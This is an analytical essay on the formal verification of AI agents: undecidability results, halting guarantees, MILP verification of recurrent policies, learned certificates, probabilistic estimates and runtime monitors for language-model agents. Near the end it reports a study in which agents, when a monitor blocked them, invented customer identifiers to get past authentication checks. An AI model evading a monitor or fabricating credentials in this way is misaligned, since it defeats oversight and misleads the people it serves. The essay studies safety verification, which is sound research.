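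Fox (2024) makes the same distinction in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* when stating Rice's theorem, which rules out an algorithm that works for every program but not one that works for a particular program. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras's theorem still has a proof.

Even Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, accepts that the undecidability and complexity results describe the worst case and don't make every restricted system hard to verify. Großmann concludes that these results limit the prospect of a general procedure for certifying alignment in open-ended conditions.

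Some agents nevertheless can't be proved safe. Suppose an agent searches through all proofs in standard set theory and deletes the records if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If set theory is consistent, the agent is safe, but set theory can't prove that the agent is safe. Such a proof would also establish set theory's own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) uses Gödel's work to argue that any formal framework adequate for general AI will miss some true safety claims. That is correct, but it doesn't show that safety is unprovable for the agents people want to deploy.

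In practice, a verifier doesn't have to classify every program. It has to be right whenever it approves one, and otherwise it can answer "don't know". An informal proof by Melo and colleagues shows that no verifier can always give a correct yes or no. Given any verifier, they construct a model that contains the verifier's code and runs it on the model itself. The model gives a harmful answer if the verifier approves it, and behaves well otherwise. If the verifier answers "don't know", the model therefore behaves well, and the verifier has only failed to approve one safe but very odd model.

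Every verifier of this kind fails to approve some safe programs. Rice's theorem gives no indication of whether these include many useful agents.

A further objection is that developers don't write a trained agent line by line, so they have to check whatever training produces. Fox quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote that a machine viewed as a black box "might as well have arrived from outer space". Russell argued that people are not in that position, because they decide what to build. Fox replies that today's deep networks are so opaque that developers nearly are.

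Still, training produces networks of a known architecture, not arbitrary programs. Verification is also undecidable for some architectures, such as recurrent networks with exact arithmetic, but a verifier can still approve some of these networks. If it doesn't approve one, the developers can train another. This works only if the verifier approves an agent capable enough to be useful, which depends on the verification method and the agent.

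### Agents that always halt

Melo and colleagues don't regard alignment as hopeless either. They recommend building models from parts with proven properties instead of checking finished models, and their main requirement is that the model always halts. The title of the journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), overstates their claim. They concede in the text that halting makes a model's alignment decidable but doesn't make the model aligned.

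Their simplest example is a feed-forward network, which always performs the same number of operations. If its input has L bits, one can check it by running it on all 2^L inputs and applying the judge to each output. They give 2^80 as an example of a tractable limit, which would restrict this check to inputs of at most 80 bits, or ten characters of plain text.

They also state that guaranteed halting makes other non-trivial properties decidable, but this is true only if the length of the inputs is also limited. The strange adding program halts on every pair of numbers, but no algorithm can decide for all programs of this form whether they add correctly.

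A time limit that grows with the input has the same weakness. Fox argues that Rice's theorem doesn't cover many of the properties people want, because they depend on speed, which is not semantic. For example, a self-driving bus about to crash may have less than a second to choose where to steer. But Fox acknowledges that a property outside Rice's theorem can still be undecidable. The adding program runs T for only about *a* steps, so its correctness is just as hard to decide if it must also finish within a suitable limit that grows with *a*.

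Whether a program halts within a fixed number of steps is decidable. For example, the Alignment Forum's article on *Rice's theorem* notes that running a program for five steps shows whether it halts within five steps. The program can read only a small part of its input in that time, so checking every possible input involves only finitely many cases.

The requirement that a system halt on every run is AF "halted", which is on the harder side of the split, and no algorithm can check it for arbitrary programs. Melo and colleagues avoid this check by adding a step counter. The counter starts at some number N, every step lowers it by 1, and the system stops when it reaches 0. Every run then halts within N steps, whatever the agent does. Confirming this only requires checking that every step lowers the counter, which is a one-step condition.

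Language-model software already limits the number of tokens in a reply, but an agent calls the model repeatedly in an outer loop, and Melo and colleagues point out that this loop needs its own limit. For that limit to guarantee that the agent halts, every step must finish, including calls to outside tools, and the agent must not be able to reset the loop counter or start a copy of itself that has no counter.

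A programming language can guarantee halting without a fixed N. As a reply in *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* explains, some languages, such as Coq, have type systems that accept only programs that halt. Coq allows a function to call itself only if some argument gets smaller each time. It therefore rejects some programs that would halt, as any checker that accepts only halting programs must.

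Melo and colleagues also propose a utility function that subtracts a penalty for running time, and this penalty eventually exceeds any possible reward. This gives the agent only an incentive to halt, though they describe it as a mathematical guarantee. It works if the agent maximises that function and can stop, and a verifier would have to establish both.

For models that always halt, they prefer *masking* to checking every input. The system runs the judge on each output and replaces any output the judge rejects with one it accepts. Like a shield, masking requires no analysis of the model. However, a judge that considers only the immediate effect of each output may intervene too late to keep the hot-water tank from overflowing.

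### Finite hardware and agents that change

Replying directly to Melo and colleagues, Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can decide whether one fixed finite system is safe, though the search may take too much computation to be practical. But Gumbau Mezquita argues that a guarantee for a general AI must cover every finite configuration the system might come to have.

The argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every first-order sentence, whether it is true in all finite structures. For any Turing machine, one can write a sentence that describes a complete halting run, using the structure's elements to represent moments in time and cells of the tape. Some finite structure satisfies this sentence exactly when the machine halts, so the sentence's negation is true in all finite structures exactly when the machine never halts.

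Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a decision procedure that works for all sentences, just as Rice's rules out one that works for all programs. A single proof can still establish a particular property for every finite size. For example, a proof that a program is safe with an unlimited stack also covers every finite stack. If the hardware has a maximum size, there are only finitely many configurations to check.

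The paper then considers self-modifying agents, in which an update rule turns each program into its next version. For certain update rules, Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it and its next version are both safe or both unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even if an agent is known to be safe now, no algorithm can decide whether its next version will be. An example in the paper shows that this doesn't follow. In the example, "safe" means "halts on every input", and the update makes a program run forever on every input except 0. No updated program is safe, so if the current version is known to be safe, an algorithm can always answer that the next one won't be. The undecidable question is whether the current version is safe.

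The conclusion is true for some other update rules. Suppose the current version answers one particular prompt with a harmless description of a machine T, and the update produces a version that runs T and then does harm if T halts. The current version may be easy to verify, but no algorithm can decide in every such case whether the next version is safe.

The paper also claims that nobody can certify lasting safety until an agent's behaviour stops changing. A counterexample is an agent that answers from a list of approved replies and adds a new approved reply every day. Its behaviour never stops changing, but every version is safe because safety is an inductive invariant, meaning that the first version is safe and each update preserves safety. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the permitted updates can avoid the theorem, but regards this as giving up some of the system's capacity to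 improve itself.

According to the paper, having one AI supervise another doesn't help, because an adequate supervisor would have to be equally general and would need its own supervisor. But a short, fixed program can check a proof about a much more powerful system. The paper considers this arrangement, requiring the agent to supply a proof of safety before it acts, but objects that the agent could not take safe actions whose proofs are too complex. Any verifier that may answer "don't know" has the same limitation.

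Gumbau Mezquita is right that testing alone can't establish safety on infinitely many inputs. For any finite set of tests, some agent passes all of them and misbehaves on every other input. Gumbau Mezquita extends this conclusion to every verifier that finishes in finite time, arguing that such a verifier can inspect only a finite part of the agent's behaviour. But a verifier can also read the agent's code, and a finite proof about the code can cover infinitely many inputs.

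## How are agents with memory verified in practice?

Practical tools prove a property, refute it or return "unknown". Hosseini and colleagues built such a tool for agents with memory, and they proved that no tool can give a definite answer in every case for recurrent agents.

The tool requires the network, the environment and the starting states to be *piecewise linear*, meaning that each can be described by a finite list of linear inequalities combined with "and" and "or". ReLU networks qualify. For environments whose physics involves sines and cosines, the tool uses piecewise-linear approximations. A proof then carries over to the original environment only if the approximation allows everything the original can do.

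### Following an agent for a fixed number of steps

Suppose we want to check whether an output is at most 2 after three steps on every run. The tool *unrolls* the system by making a copy of all the variables for each step and linking each copy to the next with the rules of the network and the environment.

The fast way to analyse the result is *bound propagation*, which keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each variable. Hosseini and colleagues illustrate it with a small network that has two inputs between 0 and 1 and a memory z that starts at 0. Each step computes

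- y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- new z = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + z)

Since y₁ is at most 1 and y₂ is at least 0, the upper bound on z rises by 1 per step. This proves that z is at most 2 after two steps. After three steps the bound is 3, and the answer is "unknown" because bound propagation can prove a property but can't refute one. In fact z always stays at 0, because y₁ is never larger than y₂. Bound propagation misses this because it treats y₁ and y₂ as independent.

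The printed algorithm also mistakenly evaluates the final expression at only two points, one with all variables at their lower bounds and one with all at their upper bounds. An expression such as x − y is largest when x is at its upper bound and y is at its lower bound, so the algorithm can accept a false property. A correct test uses the worse bound for each variable separately.

The exact method is *mixed-integer linear programming* (MILP). A solver maximises a linear expression subject to linear constraints, in which some variables must be whole numbers. To encode y = ReLU(x), one adds a switch δ that is 0 or 1 and a constant M larger than any size x can have:

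y ≥ x, y ≥ 0, y ≤ x + M(1 − δ), y ≤ Mδ

These constraints force y = x when δ is 1 and y = 0 when δ is 0. The solver finds the largest output that any run can produce at the chosen step, and that value determines whether the answer is yes or no.

The switches make verification slow. Over ten steps, a network with 64 ReLUs has 640 switches, with 2^640 possible settings. Hosseini and colleagues therefore run bound propagation first and use its results to fix switches in advance, a technique called *adaptive splitting*. In the small network, x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the switch for y₂ is always 1.

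### From a fixed number of steps to all of them

The tool has three methods for properties without a time limit. *Bounded search* unrolls the system for k steps. It proves AF p if every run reaches p within k steps, and disproves AG p if some run violates p within k steps.

*Lasso search* looks for a run that avoids p throughout and returns exactly to an earlier state, including the agent's hidden state. If it finds one, the system can repeat the loop forever, so AF p is false.

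The third method looks for an inductive invariant in two ways. Suppose a controller halves its deviation x at every step, while a disturbance adds a number between −1 and 1. The deviation starts at 0, can take values from −100 to 100, and must never exceed 3 in absolute value.

One way is to start from the initial state and keep adding successors until no new states appear. Here the bound on the size of x keeps growing (1 after one step, 1.5 after two, 1.75 after three), so the search never ends.

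The other way is to begin with every possible state and compute where the system can be some steps later. From anywhere in the range, the size of x is at most 51 after one step, 26.5 after two and about 2.8 after seven. The tool then proves AG "the size of x is at most 3" by checking only the first few steps from the real starting state.

A person might instead guess the invariant "the size of x is at most 2". Halving 2 and adding 1 gives 2, so no step leaves this set.

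Hosseini and colleagues tabulate what each method can do. All properties in the table concern every run, and "p releases q" means that q stays true up to and including the first state where p is true, or forever if p never is.

| Method | AG p | AF p | p until q | p releases q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bounded search | refute | prove | prove or refute | prove or refute |
| Lasso search | neither | refute | refute | refute |
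| Invariant | prove | refute | refute | prove |

An invariant showing that p never happens refutes AF p, but a lasso can't prove AG p, because it shows only that p stays true on one run.

The lasso search has a mistake, though. For each number of steps, the printed algorithm computes the set of states the system can be in without having met p, and it reports a lasso if two of these sets overlap. Suppose a system can start in a or b, a leads to b, and b leads to a state where p holds. The system can be in b after zero steps or after one, so the sets overlap, yet every run meets p. A correct search must find two equal states on the *same* run. The mixed-integer encoding can express this, since it has variables for every step.

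The argument for refuting "p releases q" has a similar gap. It combines a lasso on which p never holds with a violation of q, but the two may lie on different runs. The gap matters little because a violation of this property is always a finite run, which bounded search can find.

A correct lasso search is still incomplete for infinite-state systems. Moshe Vardi and Pierre Wolper showed that in a finite-state system, every false formula of linear temporal logic has a lasso-shaped counterexample. *A Short Counterexample Property for Safety and Liveness Verification* (2016) points out that this result doesn't apply directly to infinite-state counter systems, and proves a similar result for a class of them that models fault-tolerant distributed algorithms.

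The job program from the first section has no such counterexample. AF "idle" is false there, but the only run from (collect, 0) that avoids idling adds jobs forever and never repeats a state, so lasso search finds nothing. Bounded search can't refute AF properties, and no invariant can show that the program never becomes idle, because some runs do reach idle. All three methods would return "unknown" at every depth.

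The model checker for BPP by Zhao and colleagues has the same weakness for EG. It decides reachability exactly, but for EG p it only searches for a run that keeps p true for k steps. For a plain condition p, a failed search shows that EG p is false, but a successful one doesn't show that EG p is true, since p may fail at the next step.

### Cart-pole, pendulum and lunar lander

Hosseini and colleagues tested their tool on recurrent policies trained in standard simulated environments, with a limit of 10,000 seconds per question on a 16-core workstation.

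In the cart-pole environment, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. The property was AG "the pole's angle is at most ε and the cart is within 1 unit of the centre", for angles between 4.5 and 18 degrees. (As printed, the formula limits the angle on one side only, so a pole that falls the other way doesn't violate it.)

- The policy with one layer of 16 units failed at every angle, and the tool needed less than 3 seconds each time to show it.
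- The policy with two layers of 16 units passed at every angle, in 5 to 12 seconds.
- For the policy with one layer of 32 units, the tool found an invariant at 4.5 degrees in 41 seconds. It took 7,571 seconds at 9 degrees and ran out of time at 6 and 18.

The last two policies have the same number of recurrent units, so size alone doesn't determine how hard an agent is to verify. The timeouts were also avoidable, because a pole that stays within 4.5 degrees also stays within 6 and 18, so the first proof covers the other three cases.

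The property checked in the pendulum environment was AF "the pendulum is nearly upright", with four thresholds for "nearly" and a search depth of 20 steps. Bound propagation alone settled none of the cases. The tool took about 30 to 180 seconds with 10 recurrent units and 2,156 to 6,903 seconds with 20. With two layers of 10 units, it finished for only one threshold, after 8,626 seconds. If the implementation follows the printed lasso search, any refutations among these results need to be rechecked.

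The lunar-lander experiment asked a bounded question: is the lander's tilt below a given angle after exactly t steps? The policy had two recurrent layers of 32 units. For the tightest angle, 6 degrees, the times in seconds were:

| Steps | 2019 method: unroll into a feedforward network | 2023 method: MILP | MILP with bound propagation and adaptive splitting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 195 | 12.5 | 0.1 |
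| 5 | 8,649 | 78 | 50 |
| 6 | timed out | 93 | 73 |
| 10 | timed out | 1,392 | 396 |

Hosseini and colleagues describe the gain over the 2023 method at larger numbers of steps as about tenfold, but their figures show that it is at most about fourfold. The gain is much larger for the first two steps, where bound propagation alone is enough.

They also checked teams of two and four agents that had to cover landmarks without colliding. Each agent's network had two layers of only 8 units, and the properties covered at most nine steps at a time. Verification time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) still lists recurrent policies, multi-agent systems and long horizons among the field's main challenges.

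### What a proof looks like

A proof about infinitely many steps has to be finite. Each operator needs its own kind:

| Claim | Proof object | What one has to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EF p | a finite run that ends in a p-state | every step of the run is possible |
| AG p | an inductive invariant made of p-states | it contains the start, and no step leaves it |
| AF p | a ranking function | every step lowers its value until p is true |
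| EG p | a set of p-states | it contains the start, and from each of its states some step stays inside |

A *ranking function* assigns each state a value that can't decrease forever, such as a natural number. While the job program drains, the function can assign n + 1 to (drain, n) and 0 to the idle state. Each step lowers the value by 1, so the program must become idle.

Natural numbers don't always work as values. In the countdown system from the second section, every run from (0, 1) ends, but runs can have any length because lowering y may raise x to any value, so no natural number is large enough as the value of (0, 1). The pair (y, x) works if one compares y first and x only when the values of y are equal. General proof rules, such as those in *Efficient CTL Verification via Horn Constraints Solving* (2016), therefore use *well-founded* relations, which have no infinite descending sequences.

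For EG, the set doesn't need to contain a loop. In the job program, the set of all collect states proves EG "not idle", because adding a job in any collect state leads to another collect state. The set also refutes AF "idle", which bounded search, lassos and invariants couldn't do.

Checking such a set is harder for a solver than checking an invariant. To check an invariant, the solver looks for one step that leaves it. To check a set for EG, it must show that every state has some step that stays in the set, and most solvers are much weaker on this mixture of "every" and "some". The difficulty disappears if the proof includes a rule for choosing the step, such as "always add". This rule is a policy, as in the questions about whether a safe policy exists.

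Requirements such as "after every request, the agent eventually switches off" combine the two sides. *Verifying LTL for Infinite State Systems via Termination Analysis* (2026) uses a classical reduction for them. A finite automaton runs alongside the system and accepts exactly the runs that violate the requirement, by visiting certain states infinitely often. The requirement therefore holds if every run of the combined system visits these states only finitely often. A ranking function that falls at each such visit and never rises in between can prove this.

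If a claim is true, the corresponding object exists. For example, when AG p is true, the reachable states form an invariant. *CTL\* Verification and Synthesis using Existential Horn Clauses* (2024) proves a result of this kind, called relative completeness, for a rule that excludes infinite runs of a certain type. It shows that suitable sets and relations exist whenever the property holds. But someone still has to write them down in a notation that a program can check.

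For GCS, gap clauses can always describe an invariant when AG p is true, because backward search computes one. No notation can give every true EG formula a proof that a program can check. If one did, an algorithm could confirm every true EG formula by trying all possible proofs in turn, but no algorithm can do this for GCS. By the same argument, in any notation, some safe recurrent agents with exact arithmetic have no checkable proof of safety.

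### Learned certificates

Even if a short certificate exists, finding it is the main practical difficulty, according to Abate (2025) in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, which describes how machine learning can help. A neural network serves as the certificate and is trained on sampled states. A solver then searches all states for a violation of the proof rule. Any violation is added to the training data, and the loop ends when the solver proves that none remain. Errors during training don't undermine the guarantee, because it rests only on this final check.

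A language model can replace the learner. In *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes a certificate as a formula, together with a control policy if the system needs one. Solvers and the proof assistant Lean then check the certificate's conditions.

One of their examples has two state variables that change continuously. The system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never come within 1 of the point (2, 2). The model proposed the function W = 1 − x₁² − x₂², along with formulas for two control inputs. Four conditions had to hold:

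- The control inputs stay within their limits.
- W is at least 0 at every starting state.
- W is negative at every unsafe state.
- W is increasing wherever it equals 0.

The last condition means that a run can never cross from the region where W is positive or zero to the region where it is negative. The disc of radius 1 around the origin is therefore an invariant. Solvers proved the first three conditions. The last contains a cosine, and the only suitable solver stopped without an answer after 30 seconds. A second language-model agent then wrote a Lean proof, which Lean accepted on the third attempt. This agent can change the proof but not the statement being proved, so a bad proof can delay verification but can't produce a false guarantee.

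On a benchmark of 105 problems, the system found and verified certificates for 81, or 77%. Without feedback from failed attempts, the rate was 17 percentage points lower. For 22 of the 81 certificates, the solvers alone did not settle at least one condition. A failed search is inconclusive, because the system being checked may be unsafe or the model may not have found the right formula.

These problems are far smaller than verifying a trained agent with memory would be. Only 25 of them have five or more state variables, and the policies are short formulas. A certificate for a recurrent agent must also cover its hidden state, which would add 64 variables for the lunar-lander policy.

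Another way to reduce the work is to verify a neural certificate only over the region the system is about to enter. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a monitor that predicts this region and verifies the certificate there while the system runs. This avoids a proof for the whole state space, but nobody knows before the system starts whether every check will succeed.

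### Estimating how often an agent goes wrong

Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use sampling instead of proof. They fix one situation, such as an agent standing next to an obstacle. The hidden state depends on how the agent got there, so the agent may choose a safe action after one history and crash after a different one. Their method, RNN-ProVe, estimates the share of possible hidden states that lead to a bad action.

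Most combinations of numbers in a hidden state can't result from any real history, so RNN-ProVe records which hidden states occur in which situations during training, and trains a classifier to recognise feasible ones. It then samples up to a million random hidden states, keeps those the classifier accepts and runs the policy on each.

On grids where the agent has to avoid obstacles, the results for a million samples were:

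| Grid | Share of bad hidden states, exact solver | Without the classifier | RNN-ProVe | Stated error margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 × 4 | 1.43% (216 seconds) | 23.87% | 1.42% | 1.0 points |
| 8 × 8 | 13.01% (1,051 seconds) | 21.24% | 13.37% | 1.05 points |
| 16 × 16 | timed out after 45 minutes | 4.94% | 0.79% | 2.61 points |

The exact solver used the same classifier. RNN-ProVe needed less than 0.03 seconds in each case, and the margins hold with 99% confidence. In the column without the classifier, impossible hidden states raise the estimate on the smallest grid from about 1% to 24%. For two agents that push a box together, RNN-ProVe gave estimates of 1.2% and 1.7% on two grid sizes.

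The error margin has three parts: the classifier's measured error rate, the uncertainty in that measurement and the sampling error. Keeping the sampling error below ε with probability 1 − δ requires at least ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) accepted samples. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.0005, this is about 10,400. Halving ε quadruples the number, so measuring very rare failures requires very large samples.

The guarantee covers the agent's choice in one situation, not whether the agent can reach an unsafe state over time, so it doesn't answer an EF or AG question. It also gives all accepted hidden states equal weight, although some may occur far more often than others in operation. On the 16 × 16 grid, the margin is larger than the estimate, so the result is compatible with no violations.

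The margin itself is too narrow. The theorem measures error as a fraction of all hidden states, but the reported percentages are shares of the accepted ones, which make up only about 13% of the samples on the largest grid. The classifier is wrong in 1.64% of cases on that grid. If this rate applies to all the sampled hidden states, mistakes could shift the reported share by up to 13 percentage points. Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that the method is also limited to discrete states, observations and actions, and that the classifier can be only as good as the range of histories covered in training.

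### Language models as policies

Exact checking is possible for a language model that has no memory. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) describe each state of a small environment to the model in a prompt and ask for an action. Their tool adds only the states that this action can lead to, and repeats this until no new states appear. The probabilistic model checker Storm then computes the exact probability that the agent ever reaches a bad state. If that probability is 0, EF "bad" is false for the model and environment together.

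In one environment, the agent crosses a frozen lake of 16 cells and often slips sideways. Four small open models fell into the water with probability 96% to 98%, compared with 18% for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. A fifth, Mistral 7B, satisfied the safety property because it never fell in. But it could never reach the goal, because it could reach only four states and even the shortest path passes through seven cells.

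Running the language models took up most of the verification time. Checking a simplified stock market with 691 reachable states took 678 seconds with a 3-billion-parameter model, and timed out after five hours with a smaller model that reasons at length before answering.

The method depends on the agent having no memory. Each prompt contains only the current state, and a fixed random seed ensures that the same prompt always gets the same reply, so one query per state is enough. If the prompt also contained the history, each history would be a separate state. On the frozen lake, where each move has up to three outcomes, there could be about 3.5 billion histories after 20 moves.

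Research on language-model agents with tools usually deals only with finite runs. Dantas and colleagues, who surveyed 38 studies published from 2022 to 2026, define an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions and use a version of temporal logic for finite runs, in which "eventually" means "before the plan ends". For plans of bounded length, every such question is bounded, so the difference in decidability between EF and EG doesn't arise.

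Even so, the survey reports that verified systems handle plans of only about 5 to 30 actions. A tool that analyses workflow graphs before deployment can check up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. But it needs the whole graph in advance, and most deployed agents choose their actions as they run.

The most mature approach for such agents is *runtime monitoring*, in which a program checks each action before the agent carries it out. A monitor can enforce a rule such as "never delete the records" if it can recognise deletions. It can't detect a violation of "the agent eventually switches off" unless the rule has a deadline. It also can't check actions the agent hasn't yet generated, so its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons.

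In the study mentioned earlier, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents ran on two small open-weight models and were tested on τ-Bench, a benchmark of customer transactions under written rules. When the monitor blocked one approach, the agents often invented customer identifiers to get past the authentication checks, and kept trying new ones when those failed.

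Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this finding as Very Low, the lowest of four levels in the GRADE system for rating evidence. At this level, further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. They chose this rating because the finding comes from a single study in one narrow domain, without reported confidence intervals. Two other benchmarks show a similar gap between safe actions and safely completed tasks, but they measure it differently. The number of tasks the same models complete safely without the monitor would also be needed to determine how much of the failure it caused.

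Besides blocking actions, a monitor can steer the model towards a permitted one. Agent-C, another system in the survey, does this while the model is still writing its tool call. With GPT-5, the share of runs that followed the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. The survey also rates the evidence for perfect compliance Very Low, and the result covers only the rules written down for retail and airline tasks.
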